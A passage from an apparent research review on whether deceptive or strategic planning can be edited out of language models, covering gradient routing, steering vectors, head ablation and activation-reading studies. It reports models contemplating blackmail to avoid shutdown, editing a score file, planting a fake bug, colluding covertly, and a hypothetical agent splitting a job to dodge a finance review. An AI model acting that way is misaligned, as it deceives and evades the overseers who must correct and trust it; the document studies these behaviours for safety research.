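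Even if all this worked, the training would only have added a mechanism that disrupts the model's activations when they represent a deceptive aim. The model could still use its full planning ability for any scheme that the mechanism failed to detect.

A comparison by Zou and colleagues supports this view of the method. They trained simple probes to recognise harmful activations and used them to stop the model's output without changing the model. They set the probes to cause about as many refusals of harmless requests as circuit breakers do. Averaged over five conditions, Mistral's rate of harmful answers was 80.6% with neither, 19.0% with a linear probe, 14.3% with a small neural network probe, and 11.2% with circuit breakers. Most of the benefit therefore came from recognising the harmful activations. The attackers did not know about the probes, so the probes might do worse against someone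 who did.

If the approach's success depends mostly on recognition, a researcher could use fairly little compute to find out whether it has any chance with scheming. The test would be whether a probe can tell deceptive plans from honest ones in matched pairs like the van examples. Failure would suggest that retraining would also work poorly, at least at the layers the probe reads, while success would justify the additional compute needed for retraining.

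### Building a part that comes out

All of these methods start from a trained model, in which useful and harmful abilities may already rely on the same parts of the network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead intervene during training, aiming to confine a capability to a chosen region that they can then delete.

A network learns by computing a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which each weight should change to reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the training example. If a is the output of some component and m is its mask, the component passes on

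m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where "stop" leaves the value unchanged but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask doesn't affect what the network computes. It affects only what the network learns. With m = 1 the component learns from the example as usual, and with m = 0 no learning signal passes back through it. A researcher who sets m to 0 everywhere except in one region forces the lesson into that region.

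A small test on handwritten digits shows that gradient routing can separate abilities that would normally overlap. The researchers trained a network to compress images into a code of 32 numbers and reconstruct them from it. When such a network was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, its code also worked well for 5 to 9, presumably because digits share lines and curves. Gradient routing, combined with a penalty that kept the code sparse, put 0 to 4 in one half of the code and 5 to 9 in the other. A second network given only the half for 5 to 9 could reconstruct those digits, but it produced nearly the same image for all the others.

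The most realistic test used a 0.7-billion-parameter language model. The researchers routed 20 virology words and word-pieces, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 dimensions in each of the first eight layers, and later deleted those dimensions. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose above its starting level.

| Text | After deletion | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
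| Ordinary educational text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Immediately after the deletion, the model had lost more on ordinary text than on biology. The loss on biology became the larger one only after 32 training steps on ordinary text and a short attempt to restore the biology with two examples. The rest of the network had apparently come to depend on the region but could quickly adjust to losing everything in it except the biology. The region also held more than the 20 words, since leaving them out of the measurement reduced the lasting loss on biology only from 0.182 to 0.171.

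Gradient routing still worsens performance on other material, even after such repairs. In a model trained on children's stories, the researchers routed stories about forests and trees to a removable part. The model got worse at the other stories in proportion to the amount of data they routed. When every forest story was labelled, the model resisted relearning best if those stories were left out of training, but when only some were labelled, gradient routing removed more than leaving out the labelled ones did.

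Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to what they call absorption. Once the region has learned from the labelled stories, it also helps to predict the unlabelled ones, so training does less to teach the rest of the network about forests. This would be valuable for removing scheming, because nobody is likely to label every example of it.

With planning, however, absorption could be a drawback. Suppose a developer routes labelled examples of scheming to a region, and the region learns to look ahead because scheming requires it. The region might then help with ordinary planning too, and the rest of the network would be under less training pressure to learn to plan. Deleting the region would remove the scheming along with much of the useful planning. Nobody tested this in the experiments on text, where the target was always a topic.

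The closest thing to a test on planning used an agent that moved around a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The researchers wanted it to reach the diamond, but during training they could check which of the two it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could see when a square was supervised. An ordinarily trained agent learned to avoid the ghost when supervised and to head for a nearby ghost when unsupervised.

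For gradient routing, the researchers gave the agent two modules. Supervised episodes that ended at the diamond trained only the diamond module, and those that ended at the ghost trained only the ghost module. Unsupervised episodes trained the agent normally. The researchers then ran the agent on the diamond module alone. It went to the diamond even when unsupervised, and with 5% supervision it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision.

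This is encouraging, because the researchers removed behaviour that depended on the agent being unobserved, and it could still find its way. But a grid this small requires very little looking ahead, and they removed only one destination. The agent presumably kept its ability to navigate because both modules had learned it. Doing the same in a language model would mean training one planner for honest aims and another for deceptive ones, which could be expensive. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it, and they claim only that gradient routing could make the tradeoff more favourable.

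A maze or a Sokoban level would be a harder test because the agent would need to look several moves ahead to reach either goal. If the agent still solved the level after losing one module, the researchers could check whether the remaining module had its own mechanism for finding routes or had relied on the deleted one.

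## Can parts of reasoning be switched off separately?

When a language model works through a hard problem, its chain of thought can include recalling facts, adding numbers, noticing that an approach won't work and going back to try another. Researchers have tried to change these operations one at a time. To show that two abilities are separate, an experimenter has to show that each can be damaged while the other stays intact. A result in only one direction might just mean that one task is easier and survives more damage.

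### Habits such as backtracking

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for behaviors that distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones. Their reasoning models were versions of Llama and Qwen trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. On 100 tasks, five such models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for five models without this training. A larger share of the reasoning models' sentences expressed uncertainty, tested ideas on examples, or backtracked (abandoned one approach for another). The share spent on deduction was similar.

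To find a direction for each habit, the researchers generated 500 chains of thought and had GPT-4o label the passages. They averaged the activations over the passages that showed the habit, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the average over all the chains. They added or subtracted this direction while three models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, worked on 50 new tasks. The habit took up more of the text when they added the direction and less when they subtracted it. The directions for different habits were mostly distinct.

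This is good evidence of a target effect, but the reported results cover how often each habit appeared, not how many answers were right, so they don't show whether the model became less capable. Accuracy could rise or fall, because a model that backtracks less spends less time doubting good approaches but is more likely to persist with bad ones.

At least one of these habits, backtracking, draws on a representation already present in base models, which have learned only to predict text. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) took a backtracking direction from a base model and used it to induce backtracking in a reasoning model. The direction did not simply make words associated with backtracking more likely.

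In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) then tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could reproduce this way. They studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. For each pair, a small auxiliary network sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, and the researchers trained one vector per category to push the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. The base model then solved maths problems with the reasoning model running alongside. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add to the base model.

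The table gives the percentage of problems solved for two pairs built on Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, while R1-Distill was trained by imitation.

| Reasoning model | Test | Base model | Base model with vectors | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
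| Open-Reasoner-Zero | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
| R1-Distill | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

Across all models and tests, the vectors closed about 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning and 11% for imitation. In the reinforcement-learning pairs, they changed only about 5–12% of tokens. Controls on two of those pairs suggest that the content of the vectors mattered. Adding the vector for a randomly chosen category closed 20–28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did without any vectors.

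Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation also teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could instead reflect the limits of their vectors. If they are right about reinforcement learning, an edit that removes the trigger for an ability could leave the ability in place, and something else could still trigger it. But their experiment added abilities to base models, so it doesn't measure what a reasoning model would lose if someone removed them.

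### A direction between reasoning and memory

A model can also answer a question by remembering the answer instead of working it out. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in base versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations at the last token of questions that call for reasoning, and subtracted the average for questions that call for memory.

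The researchers put school maths problems in the reasoning set and factual questions in the memory set. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they had GPT-4o score each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), then split the questions at 0.5. In Llama 3, a question's position along the resulting direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. Programming problems, which need both reasoning and memory, fell near the boundary.

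The researchers then steered the models towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards memory on memory questions. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro and from 41.1% to 48.3% on the memory part. Gemma 2 gained 15.5 points on reasoning and 12.6 on memory, but Mistral gained less than 1 point on reasoning. These gains are weak evidence about how much capability the edits remove, because each question received the edit that suited it.

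A second test applied the same edits to different kinds of question, including GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 variants made from 100 GSM8K problems by changing the numbers and other details. Subtracting the reasoning direction lowered accuracy on GSM-Symbolic more than on GSM8K, where a weak subtraction raised accuracy slightly. On the memory part of MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose steadily as the subtraction grew stronger.

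Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K problems during training and could partly answer them from memory. If so, a familiar benchmark is a poor measure of lost capability, since a model could lose some of its reasoning and still score well. But the variants might also be harder, in which case the same damage would lower scores on them more. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate the two kinds of question but asks whether that direction stays the same after further training. If it changes, a developer who kept subtracting the old direction might suppress something else.

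### Removing weights that hold memories

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised text from a model's weights without listing the passages to forget. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises as its weights move away from their trained values. The error on a memorised passage rises steeply when certain combinations of weights change, but each passage depends on different combinations. Averaging over about 20 million tokens mostly removes these steep rises, while combinations that many texts depend on keep a fairly high curvature.

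The researchers wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = sum over i and j of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Here vⱼ is a pattern in the activations that enter the matrix, uᵢ is a pattern in the error gradients at its output, and Cᵢⱼ is the weight on that pair. The estimated curvature of the piece is λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ measure how strong uᵢ and vⱼ are across the data, respectively. The researchers kept the pieces with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. Doing this to two MLP matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B had the following effect on accuracy:

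| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA, with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% |
| MMLU-Pro computer science | 26.1% | 26.3% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Working out the order of three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |

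Arithmetic got worse along with factual recall, while logical reasoning remained intact or improved slightly. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model followed the same steps as before the edit and correctly worked out that three towns had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. Its only error was adding them up to 220 instead of 260. This is a single chosen example, but it shows why a 23-point fall on GSM8K needn't mean that a model can no longer organise a solution.

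Some of the other scores that held steady are uninformative. On tasks that require tracking objects as people swap them, the model started at 34.8% with three objects, 20.4% with five and 15.2% with seven. These scores are all close to guessing, so the model had almost no ability to lose. The logic expressions and the three-object ordering task are better evidence because the model started well above chance on both.

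The loss of arithmetic may also depend on how much memorized text the edit removes. A rival method, trained to suppress a chosen list of passages, lowered the GSM8K score only to 61.0%, but the model still recited 60% of a separate set of historical quotations, compared with 16.1% after the curvature edit. The model could evidently forget the listed passages without losing a third of its GSM8K score, but broader forgetting might require that loss.

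Two studies of OLMo-2 7B together come close to showing that memory and reasoning can be switched off separately. Merullo and colleagues removed memories and kept some forms of logic, while Hong and colleagues suppressed reasoning and improved performance on memory questions. However, the studies used different edits and different tasks, and neither tested planning. In the task closest to planning, from Merullo and colleagues' study, the model judges whether a given series of moves leads back to the starting point, but doesn't choose the moves itself. Its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 62.4% after the edit.

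### Removing attention heads

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports that disabling the components most associated with recall lowered factual recall by 15% and performance on linguistic puzzles by 2%. In the same experiment, disabling the components most associated with reasoning lowered performance on the puzzles by 14% and recall by 3%. Random removals of the same size lowered each by about 2%, so the targeted removals harmed the other ability about as much as random ones did. But most of each ability survived the targeted removal, and what survived may rely on components that both abilities share.

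*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) found that retrieval (taking information from the supplied text) and recall of stored knowledge separated less evenly. It reduced the output of selected attention heads to almost zero and measured the following accuracies.

| Heads suppressed | Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, recall | Qwen3 8B, retrieval | Qwen3 8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval heads | 8.2% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 57.6% |
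| Recall heads | 75.3% | 38.4% | 71.2% | 30.3% |

In Qwen3, each group of heads mattered more for its own task. In Llama, suppressing the retrieval heads hurt recall slightly more than suppressing the recall heads did. Llama did show the expected pattern on a second measure, similarity to the reference answer, so the apparent separation depends on how answers are scored. Suppressing the heads associated with mathematics and inference hurt those abilities less than suppressing the retrieval and recall heads hurt theirs. This suggests that mathematics and inference are spread more widely through the network, and so would be harder to remove by deleting a few heads.

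Removing one component at a time can also miss damage that appears only when several are removed together. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identified groups of heads that perform different parts of deduction, such as reading facts, selecting premises and matching rules. Removing any one group, about 1% of all heads, lowered MMLU scores no more than removing random heads did. Removing all the groups together, about 3% of heads, did much more damage than removing the same proportion at random. Perhaps the remaining groups can compensate for a missing one, as later layers sometimes do.

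Results from one model family may not hold in another. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted attention heads by their role in simple logic problems. In Qwen3, removing heads with an identified role lowered accuracy much more than removing random heads did. In Llama 3.1, removing just eight heads from any role lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing more, so the roles were not cleanly separated. In Mistral, removing even random heads lowered accuracy sharply.

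The effects of removing a single head are even riskier to interpret. In a preliminary test in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), removing one head cut a model's GSM8K accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%. Removing one of only three randomly chosen heads also lowered the same model's accuracy by 45 points, so the first result is weak evidence of a head specialized for reasoning. The paper draws no conclusion, partly because the model may have stopped producing answers in a usable form instead of losing the ability to reason.

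Removing heads sometimes raises scores. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) zeroed about 5 to 10 heads that had emerged during Qwen3-8B's later training, and tested the model with its written reasoning switched off. Its score rose from 44.9% to 49.4% on graduate-level science questions and from 13.3% to 20.0% on the AIME 2025 maths competition, but fell from 67.4% to 61.4% on AMC, another maths competition. The AIME rise amounts to only two more correct answers out of 30. Even so, a head associated with reasoning isn't necessarily needed for every reasoning task.

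### Planning with disguised actions

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) edited representations that a model uses while it plans. In BlocksWorld, a player rearranges stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking one block at a time. Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the rules but replaces the words, so "pick up" might become "attack" and "unstack" might become "feast". The model has to work out from the rules what each action does before it can plan.

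The researchers gave QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, 300 four-block puzzles under 15 sets of disguised names. It solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but 35% with the first set of disguised names, writing about 16,000 tokens per puzzle. Names that suggested another coherent activity were especially misleading, and with gardening words it solved 5%. It did best with random strings, but it recognised those puzzles as BlocksWorld, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

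At intervals during the written reasoning, the researchers averaged the activations at each action's name and subtracted the average over all four actions. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the representation of "attack", a disguised name for "pick up", became more like those of the other disguised names for "pick up" and less like those of names for other actions. Around the 7,000-token mark, QwQ typically turned from examining single actions to building chains of them. Its base model developed similar representations a little more slowly when it read the same text. The base model could therefore already refine these representations, and QwQ's advantage seems to be that it writes enough for the refinement to happen.

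To test whether the refinement helped, the researchers took vectors from 40 solved puzzles and injected them early in the reasoning on 100 others. If h is the activation at an action's name and v is the refined vector for that action, the edited activation is

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

rescaled to the original length of h. They made this change between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. Vectors averaged across all the sets of names raised success by 1.8 points at layer 20 and 1.4 points at layer 40, while random vectors at layer 20 lowered it by 0.4. The gains at layers 30 and 50 were not statistically significant, and even the gain at layer 20 had a standard error of about 1 point. The largest gain was 11 points, on the first set of names, but this figure comes from the best of four layers and probably flatters the method.

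The researchers also disrupted the refinement by subtracting each action's vector between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. As a control, they subtracted the wrong actions' vectors. Subtracting the correct vectors lowered success by 2.3 points more than the control when the edit ended at layer 20, and by 2.9 points more when it ended at layer 30, with standard errors of about 1 point. The difference suggests the model was using what it had learned about the actions.

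Planning may still depend heavily on the refined representations despite these small effects, because the disruption covered only about an eighth of a typical chain of thought. After that, the model could reread the rules and work out the actions again. In a related test, QwQ kept reasonable accuracy even when the researchers temporarily replaced all the action representations with a single vector. Editing the representations throughout the whole chain would be a harder test. The study reports no results on unrelated tasks, so it is unclear whether the disruption was selective.

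The vectors came from solved puzzles but helped with puzzles that had different starting and final arrangements. This makes sense because what "attack" does to a block doesn't depend on which tower the player wants to build. Removing such a representation would probably harm planning towards any arrangement. But every goal in these puzzles was harmless and involved no other agent, so we can't tell from this transfer whether honest and deceptive plans share representations.

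Plans for any goal may use operations such as backtracking or recalling facts. Being able to weaken one of these operations therefore doesn't let researchers weaken planning towards one kind of goal without affecting planning towards another. A model that intends to mislead an auditor and a model preparing an honest report both have to recall the accounts, check their figures and abandon explanations that don't work.

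## Can strategic reasoning be removed while useful planning stays?

If honest and deceptive plans share most of their operations, an edit that stops scheming but spares useful planning would have to target the model's deceptive aim, or some judgement that only a scheming model makes. Targeting the aim could work if it has its own representation, but would fail if the model could reach the same result without that representation.

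### Deceiving without a deceptive thought

Some alignment researchers argue that removing deceptive thoughts won't stop a capable system from deceiving people. If a system would achieve more by misleading its overseers, deleting something from its activations doesn't change that fact. A good planner is good at finding and using helpful facts, so it may find this one by a route the deletion didn't block.

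Take an invented AI agent that schedules repairs for a housing association and has the goal of finishing them quickly. A finance officer reviews every job above £5,000, which takes three weeks. The developers have suppressed any representation of evading the officer's review. The agent could still proceed as follows:

1. It notices that some jobs start late and looks for a pattern in the records.
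2. It finds that jobs above £5,000 start three weeks later than the rest.
3. It adds these delays to its scheduling problem, along with prices and travel times, and searches for the fastest schedule.
4. The fastest schedule splits a £12,000 roof repair into three jobs of £4,000.

The officer never reviews the roof repair, even though the agent never considered how to hide it. Each step is useful in ordinary scheduling. A method that suppresses deceptive thoughts has little to act on in a table of prices and dates. An agent that couldn't learn from delays or divide up jobs would be a poor scheduler.

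The suppression might even push the agent towards the table. If its reasoning stalls whenever it considers the officer, a general habit of restating problems when stuck could lead it to a version without the officer. The agent could also pass the problem to another AI system that nobody has edited.

*Thoughts on solving deep deception* also argues that a system can mislead someone without ever thinking about how to deceive them. Its example is a population of organisms under pressure to replicate, whose deception it attributes more to their environment and overseer than to the organisms themselves. The solution that eventually worked was to watch for the specific outcome the overseer didn't want and stop it as it began, rather than delete anything from the organisms.

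If the argument is right, suppressing a model's open intentions to deceive should do little harm to its useful planning, because few useful tasks need them. Suppressing the indirect routes to deception should do much more harm, because they consist of general problem-solving. Removing deception from a weak model without much harm would then be little evidence that the same is possible in a stronger one, since the weak model may not know many indirect routes.

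So far this is only a thought experiment. The closest observation is that the Sokoban agent usually found a good route again, but only after researchers stopped editing its plan.

### Would an honest aim hold?

The repair agent misled the officer because speed was its only goal. If it also had the goal of keeping the officer informed, it would use the same general problem-solving to look for ways a schedule could mislead the officer, notice the split job and report it.

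Two competing goals can remain in balance. Let S be the speed of the repairs and H how well informed the officer is, and suppose the agent maximises

log S + log H

Doubling S adds as much as halving H takes away, so the agent gains nothing by working twice as fast if the officer ends up half as well informed. As H approaches zero, the second term falls without limit, so no finite gain in speed can justify complete secrecy. A stable balance is therefore possible, but training may not produce one. Penalising deception may teach the agent only to avoid getting caught.

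Deception is also hard to define exactly. Language models learned to write poetry although nobody can define it precisely, so vagueness doesn't stop a model from learning a concept. But misjudging deception does harm, unlike mistaking prose for a poem, because a model that wrongly classes the split repair as honest has already misled the officer.

Another proposal is to judge whole plans instead of single thoughts. A check on the finished schedule could test whether it would leave the officer with a false belief, however the agent produced it. If the check also penalised any plan to look for loopholes, the agent could find one only by accident. But the check would have to recognise deception in unfamiliar forms, such as a schedule that mentions no people.

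The argument against separation may also matter less in practice, because an indirect route probably takes more computation and the model may often miss it. An edit that made scheming much rarer would be valuable even if some scheming remained. It would be less valuable in more capable models, which should find the indirect routes more readily.

### Honest work also needs models of other minds

A developer could instead try to remove the model's ability to represent what other people believe and how they will react. That would make manipulation very difficult, but honest negotiators and people in many other jobs need the same ability.

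A teacher, for instance, has to represent a pupil's false belief to correct it. A pupil who thinks that 0.35 is larger than 0.5, because 35 is larger than 5, needs a different explanation from one who misread the question. The teacher may also hold back the answer for a while so the pupil can work it out. Someone testing a bank's security has to predict what the guards will overlook and may have to pose, with the bank's permission, as an engineer.

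The proposed check on finished plans also depends on the model's ability to understand other minds, because it involves predicting what the officer would believe. Removing that ability could therefore disable this safeguard as well as remove the threat.

Many valuable tasks, such as designing proteins or proving theorems, require little reasoning about other minds, so a developer could suppress that ability in systems built only for those tasks and lose little. For general assistants, the developer could keep the ability and remove only the aim of exploiting it. A swindler and a teacher both know what their listener wrongly believes, but only the swindler tries to preserve that belief. Experiments would have to determine whether models represent this difference in a way that researchers can find.

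### Aims and judgements that appear as words

Some aims and judgements seem to have their own representations. Swapping the directions for repeating and switching reversed Claude's choice between A and B, so researchers can edit the directions for at least one simple policy. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes what the J-lens showed in tests designed to bring out misconduct.

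In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. When the model read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage", "scandal" and the first part of "blackmail". At the shutdown announcement, the lens showed "threat" and "survival", and just before the model's reply it showed "leverage", "threatening" and "solution".

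Similar words appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 actually misbehaved. Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit. In another case, the model failed to find a bug and decided to plant one. The lens showed "panic" and "fake" before the model wrote anything about deception.

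Words that are active in these situations may only describe the situation, so it helps to test prompts unrelated to misconduct. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were active as it began answering 40 ordinary coding requests. Almost none of these words were active in a comparison model. Another model had learned to exploit the known biases of the systems that score answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" were active at the start of its replies even when it was asked something unrelated, such as the product of 17 and 23, but neither word was active in a comparison model.

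This is fairly good evidence that a hidden aim can have a lasting representation, separate from any particular plan. But researchers deliberately trained these aims into the models, and Neel Nanda cautions in his commentary that such training may make a model represent the narrow subject it was trained on all the time. An aim that arose in ordinary training might be represented more weakly.

A word read from a model's activations also doesn't necessarily represent something the model aims to do. Sonnet 4.5 represented "blackmail" in the email test but never attempted it. It may have needed the concept to recognise blackmail as an option and refuse it. Deleting "blackmail" might then weaken the refusal, much as deleting "France" made Claude more likely to name the country it was supposed to avoid. The email-test observations come from reading activations, not deleting them, so they don't show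 whether deletion would reduce strategic reasoning or how much it would harm useful planning.

### Removing a thought that restrained the model

The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the email test, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised the situation as staged. According to Anthropic's summary, earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario. Sonnet 4.5 never did, and the researchers tested whether recognising the test was part of the reason.

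The researchers chose 28 words and word-pieces that mark a situation as artificial, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation". Each had ranked among the lens's top 20 words at some point in six versions of the test. They ablated the corresponding directions at every token position, throughout the workspace layers. They ran each version 30 times with the ablation and 30 times without it.

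| Measure | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Model's written reasoning says the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the edit made no difference and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated group only about once in 10,000 experiments. The runs aren't fully independent, because they share six prompts, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

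In most ablated runs the model still declined to blackmail anyone, typically because it judged this wrong whatever its own situation. Recognising the test was therefore one of several restraints. But the intact model's perfect record made it look better behaved than it would be if it believed the situation was real.

Recognising a test involves judging what one's overseers are doing, and a scheming model could use that judgement to decide when to behave well. Someone trying to suppress strategic reasoning might therefore want to remove it. In this test, removing it made the model behave worse, because the judgement had been restraining its bad behaviour.

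The result also offers some support for the idea that one kind of reasoning can be removed while another stays. The edit removed, or at least weakened, the model's judgement that the scenario was staged. Yet in the 13 runs that led to blackmail, the model could still connect the affair, the shutdown and a threat that might prevent it, and plan strategically enough to make the attempt. The edit nearly eliminated statements about being tested, but the experiment did not measure whether it also reduced the model's capabilities. It measured how often the model attempted blackmail, not how well it planned, and included no useful planning tasks.

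### Was it the thought or the word?

Nanda suggests that the edit may have changed the model's behaviour by changing what it wrote, not what it believed. J-lens directions are tied to words, so removing those for "fake" and "scenario" may only stop the model from writing those words. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in writing before it acted, so a sentence like "this is clearly a test" would be part of its input at every later step. If it couldn't write that sentence, it would continue differently.

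The intact runs allow a rough check of whether the model's not saying that it is being tested is enough to cause blackmail. In 29% of them, or about 52 runs, the model never said this, and none of those runs led to blackmail. If the omission were enough, blackmail should have occurred in those runs about as often as in the ablated ones, where the rate was 7%. At that rate, 52 runs would contain no blackmail only about 2% of the time.

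This suggests that the edit affected more than the wording, which is also why Nanda expects some real effect. The comparison is imperfect because the 52 runs may have come mainly from versions of the test in which blackmail was unlikely anyway. A better control would stop the model from writing the 28 words and word-pieces without changing its activations. If blackmail stayed at zero, the effect would have to come from the internal representation. If it rose to 7%, Nanda's explanation would be enough.

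His objection applies to other attempts to remove deception by deleting the directions for words. A model that no longer writes "I should hide this" may have lost the intention, or only the ability to express it. Losing only the ability to express it would be worse than no edit, because anyone monitoring the text would lose a warning sign.

### Training an honest aim in, then taking it out

Anthropic's researchers also tried adding honest aims, which is close to the recommendation in the reply about the repair agent. They tested their method, which they call counterfactual reflection training, on Claude Haiku 4.5.

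Researchers took ten thousand tasks from Claude's training environments, let the model begin each one and stopped it at a random point. They then inserted a question, such as whether it should be thinking about any principles. To produce a good answer, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave, and had it write a few paragraphs applying them to the task. Finally, they removed the principles from the example and trained the model to produce the answer without them.

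The training covered only the reflections, not the behaviour in the tasks. If a model reasons internally with representations of what it might say, learning to talk about honesty when asked should also make it behave more honestly without being asked. The researchers checked this with two tests that never prompted the model to reflect.

In the fabrication test, the model takes over from an agent that failed to find a software bug and planted one, and must write a progress report. In the role-play test, it plays a professional with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as a legal assistant who must exaggerate risks to raise fees. Another language model graded the responses from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers then ablated the J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training, 176 for the fabrication test and 63 for the role-play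 test.

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, ablated | Trained | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role-play | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the fabrication test, the trained model scored 0.18 better than the untrained one, and the ablation cut this advantage to 0.03. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have depended on the ablated directions. The ablation didn't change the untrained model's score, so it wasn't making models dishonest in general.

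The role-play result is weaker. The ablation raised the trained model's score by 0.18 and the untrained model's by 0.10, so the trained model's advantage fell from 0.33 to 0.25. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore remained, although the change in the trained model alone would suggest a loss of just over half. Other representations must have produced the remaining benefit.

These results support the idea that something like an honest aim can have its own directions, which researchers can strengthen by training and weaken by ablation. They don't show that a dishonest aim could be removed as easily. Both tests measured only honesty, so they don't show whether the training or the ablation affected the model's ability to plan.

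The same results are also a reason not to rely on such training as a safeguard. If most of a model's honesty depends on a limited set of directions, as it did in the fabrication test, a later edit aimed at something else could remove it by accident. For example, a developer who deleted words about deception too broadly might also delete "honest" and "truth".

### What suppressing a trait costs

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, measured both the effect on the targeted behavior and any loss of general capability, but they studied character traits rather than strategic reasoning. The traits were evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make up facts, in two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. To find a direction for each trait, they gave a model instructions that encouraged or discouraged it, then subtracted the average activations of the responses without the trait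 from those of the responses with it.

The researchers then trained the models on data that brought out these traits, and compared two remedies. The first subtracted the direction while the finished model ran. This reduced the trait but could also lower the model's MMLU score, especially when the subtraction was strong. The second added the direction during training and stopped adding it afterwards. If the added direction already supplies the trait, training doesn't have to change the weights as much to produce it. The finished model showed less of the trait, and its MMLU score held up better.

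The comparison shows that the side effects of suppressing a trait depend on when and how the developer suppresses it, as well as on how the model represents it. But adding the direction during training keeps a model from acquiring a trait, which may be easier than removing one it already has.

MMLU scores did not reflect the damage from the J-space ablation, so a small drop in MMLU after suppressing sycophancy does not show how the suppression affects useful planning. Also, none of the three traits is a form of scheming. A sycophantic model, for example, may flatter out of habit, without planning anything.

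### Agents that collude

Collusion between AI agents is strategic, since each agent must consider its partner and whoever is watching. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, applied the J-lens to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model with 284 billion parameters. They used a benchmark in which four copies of a model work on a task together. In some runs, two of the four have private instructions to cooperate against the others' interests, while in control runs all four pursue the task honestly.

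Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their J-space. When honest instructions replaced the private ones, 33 of the same agents did. Words of remorse, such as "regret", appeared in the J-space of 51 colluding agents and only 3 of their honest counterparts.

The difference is large but probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the words from those unusually common in the colluders' activations. The colluders had also just read instructions to collude, so some of the words may reflect the instructions rather than an aim the agent had adopted.

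The researchers intervened on a different task, in which one agent counts cards and secretly signals the count to a partner through casual remarks. The count can be negative, neutral or hot. They swapped the partner's activations along the directions for "Negative" and "HOT" at every position except the one that produced its answer. They tried an exact swap and one 1.25 times as strong.

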